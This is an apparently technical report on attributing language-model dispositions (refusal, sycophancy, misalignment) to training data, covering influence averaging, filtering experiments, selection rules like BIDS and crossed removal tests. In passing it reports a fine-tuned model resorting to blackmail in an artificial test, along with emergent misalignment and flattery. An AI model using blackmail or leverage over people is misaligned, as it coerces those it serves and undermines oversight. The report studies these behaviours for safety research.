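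To find the responsible data, Goodfire measured the activity inside the model for a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 150 prompts, and subtracted the first from the second. It averaged the 150 differences into a single direction, then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activity between their accepted and rejected responses matched that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and retraining with the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs swapped reduced them by 78%.

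One comparison directly tested averaging over prompts. Twenty language models had written the responses in the preference data, and Goodfire wanted to remove the four that contributed most to the problem. It ranked the pairs in several ways, including by their similarity to the average of the 150 differences and by their highest similarity to any one difference. A pair that closely matches a few prompts but not the rest can rank high by the second measure and low by the first. Ranking by highest similarity led to the most effective choice of four models, which suggests that the average lost useful information. But this is only one comparison, and the rankings picked different models, which may have contributed different amounts of data.

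Goodfire also built a table with prompts as rows, preference pairs as columns and these similarities as entries, then clustered the rows and columns. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. The pairs in one cluster favoured compliance, while those in the other favoured refusal, so the preference data have opposite effects on the same kind of request. Averaging over prompts would not hide this, since one cluster's pairs would have positive scores and the other's negative. A reversal requires the same pair to change sign between prompts, and Goodfire did not report how often that happened.

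### Flattery that depends on the claim

The evidence on sycophancy is less direct. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, the researchers expected preference training on about 260,000 pairs to increase sycophancy, but their tests showed almost no overall change. They found that the trained model flattered users more in response to pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, which it had answered neutrally before the training.

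A flat average can mean that increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others, or that the test contains few or no prompts of the affected kind. Goodfire favours the second explanation, since these physics questions are too obscure for most tests to include. A full influence matrix would not show the effect either if none of its rows came from such a question.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looks for pressure towards agreement in three human preference datasets. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the direction and strength of this pressure depend on whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is, the subject, and how the preferences were collected. These results describe the preferences, so they don't show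 what a model learns from them. If a model learns these distinctions, averaging attribution scores over prompts with true and false claims would mix two different learned behaviours.

### Removing the top-scoring examples

Paulo and colleagues and Goodfire both changed a behaviour by removing the highest-ranked training data. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mostly failed to do so. They used a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished mid-training, a stage before fine-tuning that already includes reasoning and instruction-following. They fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours:

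- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal positions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 questions and scored every training example. In one method, another language model judged each text. Other methods applied a linear classifier to the model's internal activity, compared that activity before and after fine-tuning, or computed influence with EK-FAC. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of the examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing examples at random.

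Targeted removal rarely did better than random removal for any behaviour except refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Removal with the linear classifier appeared to work for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had largely failed to become an assistant and scored low on every behaviour.

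Poor attribution could explain such a result, so Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to remove half of the data.

| Removal method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
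|---|---|---|
| No removal | | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparing internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal even in this test, so its failure on the seven behaviours is weak evidence about the data. The judge and the classifier both passed, so their failures are more informative, although bad financial advice is much easier to recognise than an example that subtly encourages a liberal lean.

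Paulo and colleagues got better results from EK-FAC on an equal mix of good and bad career advice. EK-FAC was worse than a harmfulness classifier at recognising the bad advice, but removing the fifth of the data it scored highest reduced misalignment slightly more than using the classifier did. The two studies used different data and removed different amounts, and neither study explains why their results disagree.

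In a further experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. Most behaviours still appeared, but refusal did not increase. It returned when they added the quarter of examples that scored highest for refusal to the coding data. Refusal therefore seems to depend on examples that researchers can identify, which fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that training on one general refusal could restore refusal across many harmful requests. But Rosser and Lee's refusal questions all concerned potentially harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same examples also make the model refuse harmless ones.

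### Why removal might fail

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that most of these behaviours already existed before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant-like mode that almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. The coding experiment supports this, as does a test in which they started the mid-trained model's answer with "Okay, ". This made the model behave more like the fine-tuned one on most of the traits, and closed the whole gap on some. Filtering worked somewhat better when they repeated the removal test for two behaviours on a model that had not been through mid-training.

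Validating feelings doesn't fit this explanation well. Rosser and Lee gave the mid-trained model the beginnings of the fine-tuned model's answers, stopping just before a trait appeared. The mid-trained model usually continued with the trait, but it didn't for validating feelings or refusal. They concluded that fine-tuning had taught both, but filtering reduced only refusal.

They also consider a rival explanation, diffuse influence, in which every example contributes a little, even those that seem unrelated, and no small group is responsible. As they removed more and more data, the model's tendency to present both sides declined at about the same rate whether they followed the judge's ranking or removed examples at random. This fits diffuse influence, but also the first explanation, because a model with less fine-tuning data may be worse at acting as an assistant.

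Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a way to separate these possibilities ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example responses). The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and varied which model wrote the responses. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. It did both less when trained on OLMo's original responses. These two traits therefore depend on the content of the responses, and not every kind of assistant data will produce them.

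When the researchers mixed the two sources of responses at random, confusion about the date rose smoothly with the share from Gemini, as expected if the influence were diffuse. But they also removed the confusion by using OLMo's responses for just 734 of the 10,000 prompts and Gemini's for the rest. For each of those 734 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts instead had almost no effect.

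A removal test can therefore fail even when researchers have found data that can control the behaviour. Removing a Gemini response only takes away an example of the trait, and similar examples elsewhere can make up for it. Replacing it with an OLMo response also gives the model an example of behaving differently. Google DeepMind notes that removal is poorly suited to behaviours that any large enough part of the data can cause.

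### A third possibility: cancellation

Rosser and Lee did not test whether the effects of removing training examples cancelled out across their 100 questions. The examples might have raised a behaviour on some questions and lowered it on others. For instance, an essay that weighs two political positions could teach the model to present both sides only on political questions, so that it does so for a tax debate but gives a direct answer about vaccines. Removing many such essays could change a lot of individual answers without changing the average.

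If influence scores were accurate, cancellation would give even the highest-ranked examples low averages compared with their effects on single questions. A judge that only reads the text could pick examples that clearly display the behaviour but have opposite effects on different questions. Cancellation is probably not the full explanation, because it doesn't explain why training on code alone produces so many of the behaviours. No published result shows that cancellation happened in this experiment.

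The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Individual questions after targeted removal, compared with random removal | Training on responses from a model without the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Existing assistant mode | No consistent difference | The behaviour remains |
| Diffuse influence | No consistent difference | The behaviour weakens as the share of replaced responses grows |
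| Cancellation | Repeatable increases on some questions and decreases on others | No clear prediction for the average |

Chance differences between two models also go in both directions. As with influence scores, researchers should therefore group the questions using one set of training runs and measure the groups in a second set, with random removal as a control. For the second column, they would need to check that every retrained model works equally well as an assistant. Otherwise, a drop in the behaviour might only mean that fine-tuning had failed.

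Such a test needs more than the roughly one answer per question that Rosser and Lee collected. If half of all answers show the behaviour, the difference between two models on a group of 50 questions has a standard error of 10 percentage points with one answer per question. Ten answers per question would reduce it to about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs. A crossed removal test would test cancellation more directly. It removes documents chosen for one group of questions and measures the effect on every group. If cancellation is the explanation, removing the documents that raise the behaviour on one group should lower it there and raise it on another.

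## Reporting and testing more than the average

To choose documents for a removal test, a researcher has to rank them by some summary of each document's column of scores. The table shows the mean and six alternatives for the refusal example, with the explosives prompts as one cluster and the medical prompts as the other.

| Summary | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
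| Mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean after scaling rows to length 1 | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Average number of documents outscored | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean over explosives prompts | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean over medical prompts | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher of the two cluster means | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Order of choice, taking clusters in turn | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |

### Which summary suits which decision

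The mean suits a developer who cares only about the overall refusal rate for a fixed mix of prompts. The career-advice experiments had a similar goal, since they filtered data to reduce overall misalignment.

Scaling the rows first suits a developer who wants every prompt to count equally, but document 1 still scores close to zero.

Ranking has the same limitation. Vitel and Chhabra also tested a rule that counts how many other training examples a given example outscores on each validation example, then adds up the counts. In the refusal example, document 1 outscores all three others on explosives and none on medicines, so it ties with document 4. Ranking therefore addresses dominance but not cancellation. In their experiments, voting usually worked better than ranking.

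Cluster means are useful to a developer who wants to know which documents affect which prompts, or who expects the mix of prompts to change. They also help when the developer has different goals for different clusters. For example, a developer who wants more refusals on explosives and fewer on medicines can subtract the medical mean from the explosives mean. This gives 8 for document 1, 0 for documents 2 and 3, and 2 for document 4. Document 1 is therefore the most useful of the four for this purpose, although its average is zero.

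The maximum score across clusters identifies documents that strongly raise the behaviour in at least one cluster. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used the maximum to select training data for benchmarks with several subtasks. It averaged the gradients within each subtask and scored each training example by its highest influence on any subtask. In the refusal example, the maximum ranks document 1 first but doesn't show that it lowers refusal on medicines, so the minimum should be reported too. The maximum also grows with the number of clusters. If the scores in 20 clusters were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, a document's highest score would average about 1.9.

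Selection for coverage suits a developer who is building a training set and wants it to serve every cluster. It chooses documents one at a time, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. The simplest version, round-robin, goes through the clusters in turn and takes the highest-scoring remaining document for each. With room for two documents, round-robin selects documents 1 and 2. Selecting by the maximum gives documents 1 and 4, neither of which raises refusal on medicines.

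Even so, round-robin doesn't account for the harm that a document chosen for one cluster does to another. Documents 1 and 2 together add 5 on explosives but subtract 3 on medicines. A developer who wants more refusal on every prompt would do better with documents 2 and 4, which together add 3 on explosives and 1 on medicines.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared round-robin selection with averaging each example's scores across benchmarks. They selected 326,000 training examples from a pool of 5.8 million to serve seven benchmarks at once. The average benchmark result was 50.9 with round-robin and 47.9 with averaging. With another scoring method, the results were 48.0 and 44.9. Scores for school mathematics were consistently higher than those for general chat, so mathematics dominated the averaged scores. The scores measured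 similarity between texts, not influence, and each result comes from one training run.

Coverage can also mean avoiding training examples that resemble each other. In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026) kept an influence score for every pair of training and validation examples. They chose training examples by their total score, minus a penalty for having gradients similar to those of examples already chosen. With 0.5% of the data, plus up to ten synthetic examples, this method beat LESS in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 points on average. But the total still sums scores over the validation examples, so document 1 would count as irrelevant. The penalty makes the chosen training examples more varied, but it doesn't ensure that every kind of prompt benefits.

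Zhao and colleagues also tried a rule that credits each validation example only with its closest match among the chosen training examples. After about ten choices, every validation example had a close match, so the rule no longer gave a way to distinguish between the remaining candidates. The rule did worse than taking the highest scorers.

### LESS and BIDS

The best-tested alternative to these simple summaries is BIDS, which Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*. They wanted to select training data that would improve a model on seven benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and following instructions. They took 50 validation items from each benchmark and used LESS's method to compute every training example's influence on every item. Their matrix has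 training examples as rows and validation items as columns, the reverse of the layout in this report.

Average influence was much higher for MMLU's academic questions than for the logic benchmark, although the training data had less in common with MMLU. When Dai and colleagues selected 10% of the data with LESS's maximum rule, more of the selected examples had their highest influence on MMLU than on any other benchmark. But the model trained on them scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 64.9% for a model trained on a random 10%.

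The high scores may partly reflect answer length. For six of the seven benchmarks, shorter answers went with higher average influence (correlation −0.77), and MMLU had the shortest answers. LESS's use of cosines doesn't fully prevent this, because length can also affect a gradient's direction.

BIDS works as follows:

1. For each validation item, subtract the mean score over all training examples and divide by the standard deviation.
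2. Start with no examples selected.
3. For each remaining example, compare its score on every item with the average score of the examples selected so far. Its value is the largest difference in its favour on any item.
4. Add the example with the highest value, update the averages, and repeat until the selection is large enough.

In symbols, if A_ij is the normalised score of training example i on validation item j, the value of example i is

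```
max over j of  ( A_ij − average of A_kj over selected examples k )
```

An item on which the selected examples score poorly has a low average, so an example that does well on it gets a high value. Dai and colleagues tested BIDS on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, against random selection and simpler rules. The table shows the average result over the seven benchmarks when they used 5%, 10% or 15% of the data:

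| Selection rule | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| Sum over all items | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| Maximum over benchmarks (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Maximum over single items | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Maximum over single items, normalised | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

The sum ranks training examples in the same order as the average, and it did worse than random selection with 10% and 15% of the data. Normalising accounts for much of BIDS's advantage over the other rules, and choosing examples one at a time adds another 0.3 to 0.4 points. On a second model, Mistral-7B, BIDS and LESS tied at 41.0 with 5% of the data, but BIDS led 42.5 to 41.4 with 10% and 42.6 to 41.8 with 15%.

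When Dai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for four epochs instead of two on the 15% of the data that BIDS selected, the average rose to 47.1. Training on the full dataset gave 46.9 after one epoch and 46.7 after four.

Much of the advantage over random selection comes from a single benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. With 10% of the data, BIDS raised the IFEval result from 17.8 to 23.4. With 15%, BIDS raised it from 18.8 to 22.6, but random selection averaged slightly higher on the other six benchmarks (50.3 compared with 50.0). The IFEval gain fits BIDS's aim of helping neglected tasks, but it isn't a general improvement.

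BIDS also selects data for capabilities rather than dispositions. Higher accuracy is better on every benchmark, but more refusal is better only on some prompts. In the refusal example, BIDS chooses document 1 and then document 2, as round-robin does. Documents 3 and 4 then tie for third. Document 3 has no effect, but it ties because its score of zero on the medical prompts is higher than the selected documents' average there, which is negative.

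BIDS's scores are also unsuitable for finding reversals, because BIDS subtracts the mean, which can change a score's sign. The ranges that Dai and colleagues give imply that the average training example scored below −0.0015 on at least one IFEval item. Subtracting that average makes a score of −0.001 on the same item positive, so the example looks helpful.

### A crossed removal test

None of these selection experiments tests whether the same documents raise a behaviour in one prompt cluster and lower it in another. The crossed removal test mentioned earlier does, in four steps:

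1. Use the influence matrix from one training run to group the prompts. For each cluster, list the documents that raise the behaviour most and, separately, those that lower it most.
2. Write down the predicted change in every cluster for each list.
3. Retrain the model without each list, using several random seeds.
4. Measure every retrained model on new prompts from every cluster.

For the refusal example, the predicted changes are:

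| Removed | Explosives (P1, P2) | Medicines (P3, P4) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Document 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

If the researcher records only the mean, documents 1 and 3 will look the same even after retraining. The measurement should also be the one the scores describe, such as log-odds rather than the refusal rate.

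The test needs several controls:

- Removing random documents of similar number, length and origin shows what losing that much data does by itself.
- Removing documents that, like document 3, have low scores in every cluster shows whether the individual scores add anything to the average. These documents should have averages as close to zero as those of the suspected reversals.
- Removing documents chosen by topic or keyword shows whether the influence scores were necessary.
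- Testing the retrained models on unrelated tasks shows whether they still work properly.

A useful measure is the change on explosives minus the change on medicines. The predicted value is −8 for document 1, −2 for document 4, and 0 for the other two. The researcher should subtract the same difference for random removal, in case losing any data affects one cluster more than the other.

The result would count against the clusters if this measure were close to zero, with a margin of error small enough to rule out an effect of useful size. For document 1, a 95% interval from −1 to 1 would refute the prediction, while an interval from −9 to 1 would be inconclusive. The clusters would also be wrong if removing document 1 consistently lowered refusal on P1 and P3 but raised it on P2 and P4, because these are not the groups of prompts predicted to show opposite effects.

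A failed prediction could also mean that the influence scores are inaccurate. To check this, the researcher can remove documents with high average scores and see whether the mean changes as the scores predict. If it does, the scores contain some real information, and the clusters are more likely to be the problem.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of prompts. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that all the answers from one retrained model share a single training run, so they aren't independent repetitions. Suppose each cluster's mean varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the other cluster. With n runs each for the targeted and random removals, the standard error of the measure is 4/√n. Five runs of each would give a standard error of 1.8, small enough to detect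 the predicted −8 for document 1. Detecting the −2 for document 4 at two standard errors would take 16 runs of each.

A second test is to double the weight of the listed documents instead of removing them, which reverses the sign of every predicted change. This test is useful when similar documents elsewhere in the data could make up for the removed ones.

### When documents only work together

A realistic test removes hundreds of documents at once, and adding up their scores predicts the result only if their effects are independent. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly only if it has seen both document A and document B, or alternatively that either document is enough. The table shows the change in accuracy, where 1 means always correct:

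| | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of the two | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both documents needed | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Either document enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the model needs both documents, adding the effects of removing each one alone counts the same loss twice. If either document is enough, removing just one has no effect, so both look as unimportant as document 3, even though removing them together makes the model fail.

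In October 2026, Heidari and colleagues published an analysis of the case where each prompt needs a particular set of documents. The variable z_j is 1 if document j is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. The product of the z values for a prompt's required documents is 1 only if they are all present. Average accuracy is therefore a sum of such products, one for each distinct set of required documents.

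For example, suppose two of four prompts need documents A and B, while the other two need B and C. Average accuracy is then

```
accuracy  =  ½·z_A·z_B  +  ½·z_B·z_C
```

Removing A or C alone lowers accuracy by ½, and removing B alone lowers it by 1. Adding the effects of A and C correctly predicts a loss of 1 when both are removed, because no prompt needs both. Adding the effects of A and B predicts a loss of 1½, which is impossible because accuracy can only fall from 1 to 0. Adding single-document effects therefore overstates the loss when the removed documents belong to the same required set.

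The two products correspond to two prompt clusters, each defined by the documents its prompts depend on. The formula stays short even if each set contains many documents, because its length depends on the number of distinct sets. A low-rank influence matrix is simple in a different way, since it describes the effects of single documents and doesn't show what happens when several are removed together.

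The formula can't describe reversals, because in it adding a document never lowers accuracy. The more general models that Heidari and colleagues fit to data can include factors such as 1 − z_B. For instance, the product z_A·(1 − z_B) describes a behaviour that appears only if document A is present and document B is absent.

They tested these models, called tensor network datamodels, on a task with strong interactions. Small language models had to carry out three additions in a row, and the rules for two of the additions came from 24 removable groups of training examples. Three interchangeable groups taught each rule. Heidari and colleagues trained a new model on each of 1,024 combinations of groups, out of nearly 17 million possible ones, and used the results to predict other combinations. They also predicted the effect of removing all three sources of one rule. Lower numbers are better:

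| Prediction method | Error on new combinations | Error on joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Adding single effects | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Adding effects of singles and pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Best other method without tensor networks | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain of small tables | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The task was designed to suit this approach, and the advantage was smaller elsewhere. For Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on facts about sports and music, a single tensor network model explained 67% of the variation between combinations, while adding single effects explained 58%. Each observed combination requires training a model, so the method is more practical for a few dozen groups of documents than for 100,000 individual documents.

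In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) adjusted influence scores without retraining on many combinations, by adding a term for every pair of documents. The term is positive if the two documents change the model in similar ways, as measured by the target loss. When data is selected to reduce that loss, the term lowers the value of adding a document similar to one already chosen. In six small experiments that removed groups of similar examples, the correction improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects every time, by as much as 0.67.

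They also selected 5% of a large dataset to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest single scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 66.9 with the correction. The biggest failure was in school mathematics, where the model scored 19% after training on the highest-scoring examples and 47% after training on random ones. Since each selection served only one task, imbalance between tasks can't explain why the highest-scoring examples did worse than random ones. The correction covers only pairs of documents, so it can miss part of an effect that needs three or more.

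A crossed removal test can check for such effects. The researcher splits a list of documents randomly in half, then retrains the model without each half in turn and without the whole list. If removing the whole list has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each half, adding up the scores is reasonable for that list. If removing the whole list has a much larger effect than that sum, the halves probably contain documents that can replace each other.

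### What a report should contain

A report on the training data behind a disposition should include:

- the prompts, the exact measurement on each one, and what a positive score means
- the model, the stage of training, the attribution method, and any scaling of the rows
- the retained share, the number of prompts, and both figures again after scaling the rows to equal length
- each important document's mean in every prompt cluster, next to its overall average, with the number of prompts in each cluster
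- how the researchers chose the clusters, and whether topic labels would have worked as well
- the text of the documents with the clearest reversals, and whether their signs were the same in a second training run
- the predicted and measured changes in every cluster after removal, with the controls and the number of training runs
- a comparison between removing a whole list of documents and adding up the effects of removing its parts
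- the influence matrix itself, or a compressed copy, so that others can calculate scores for a different mix of prompts
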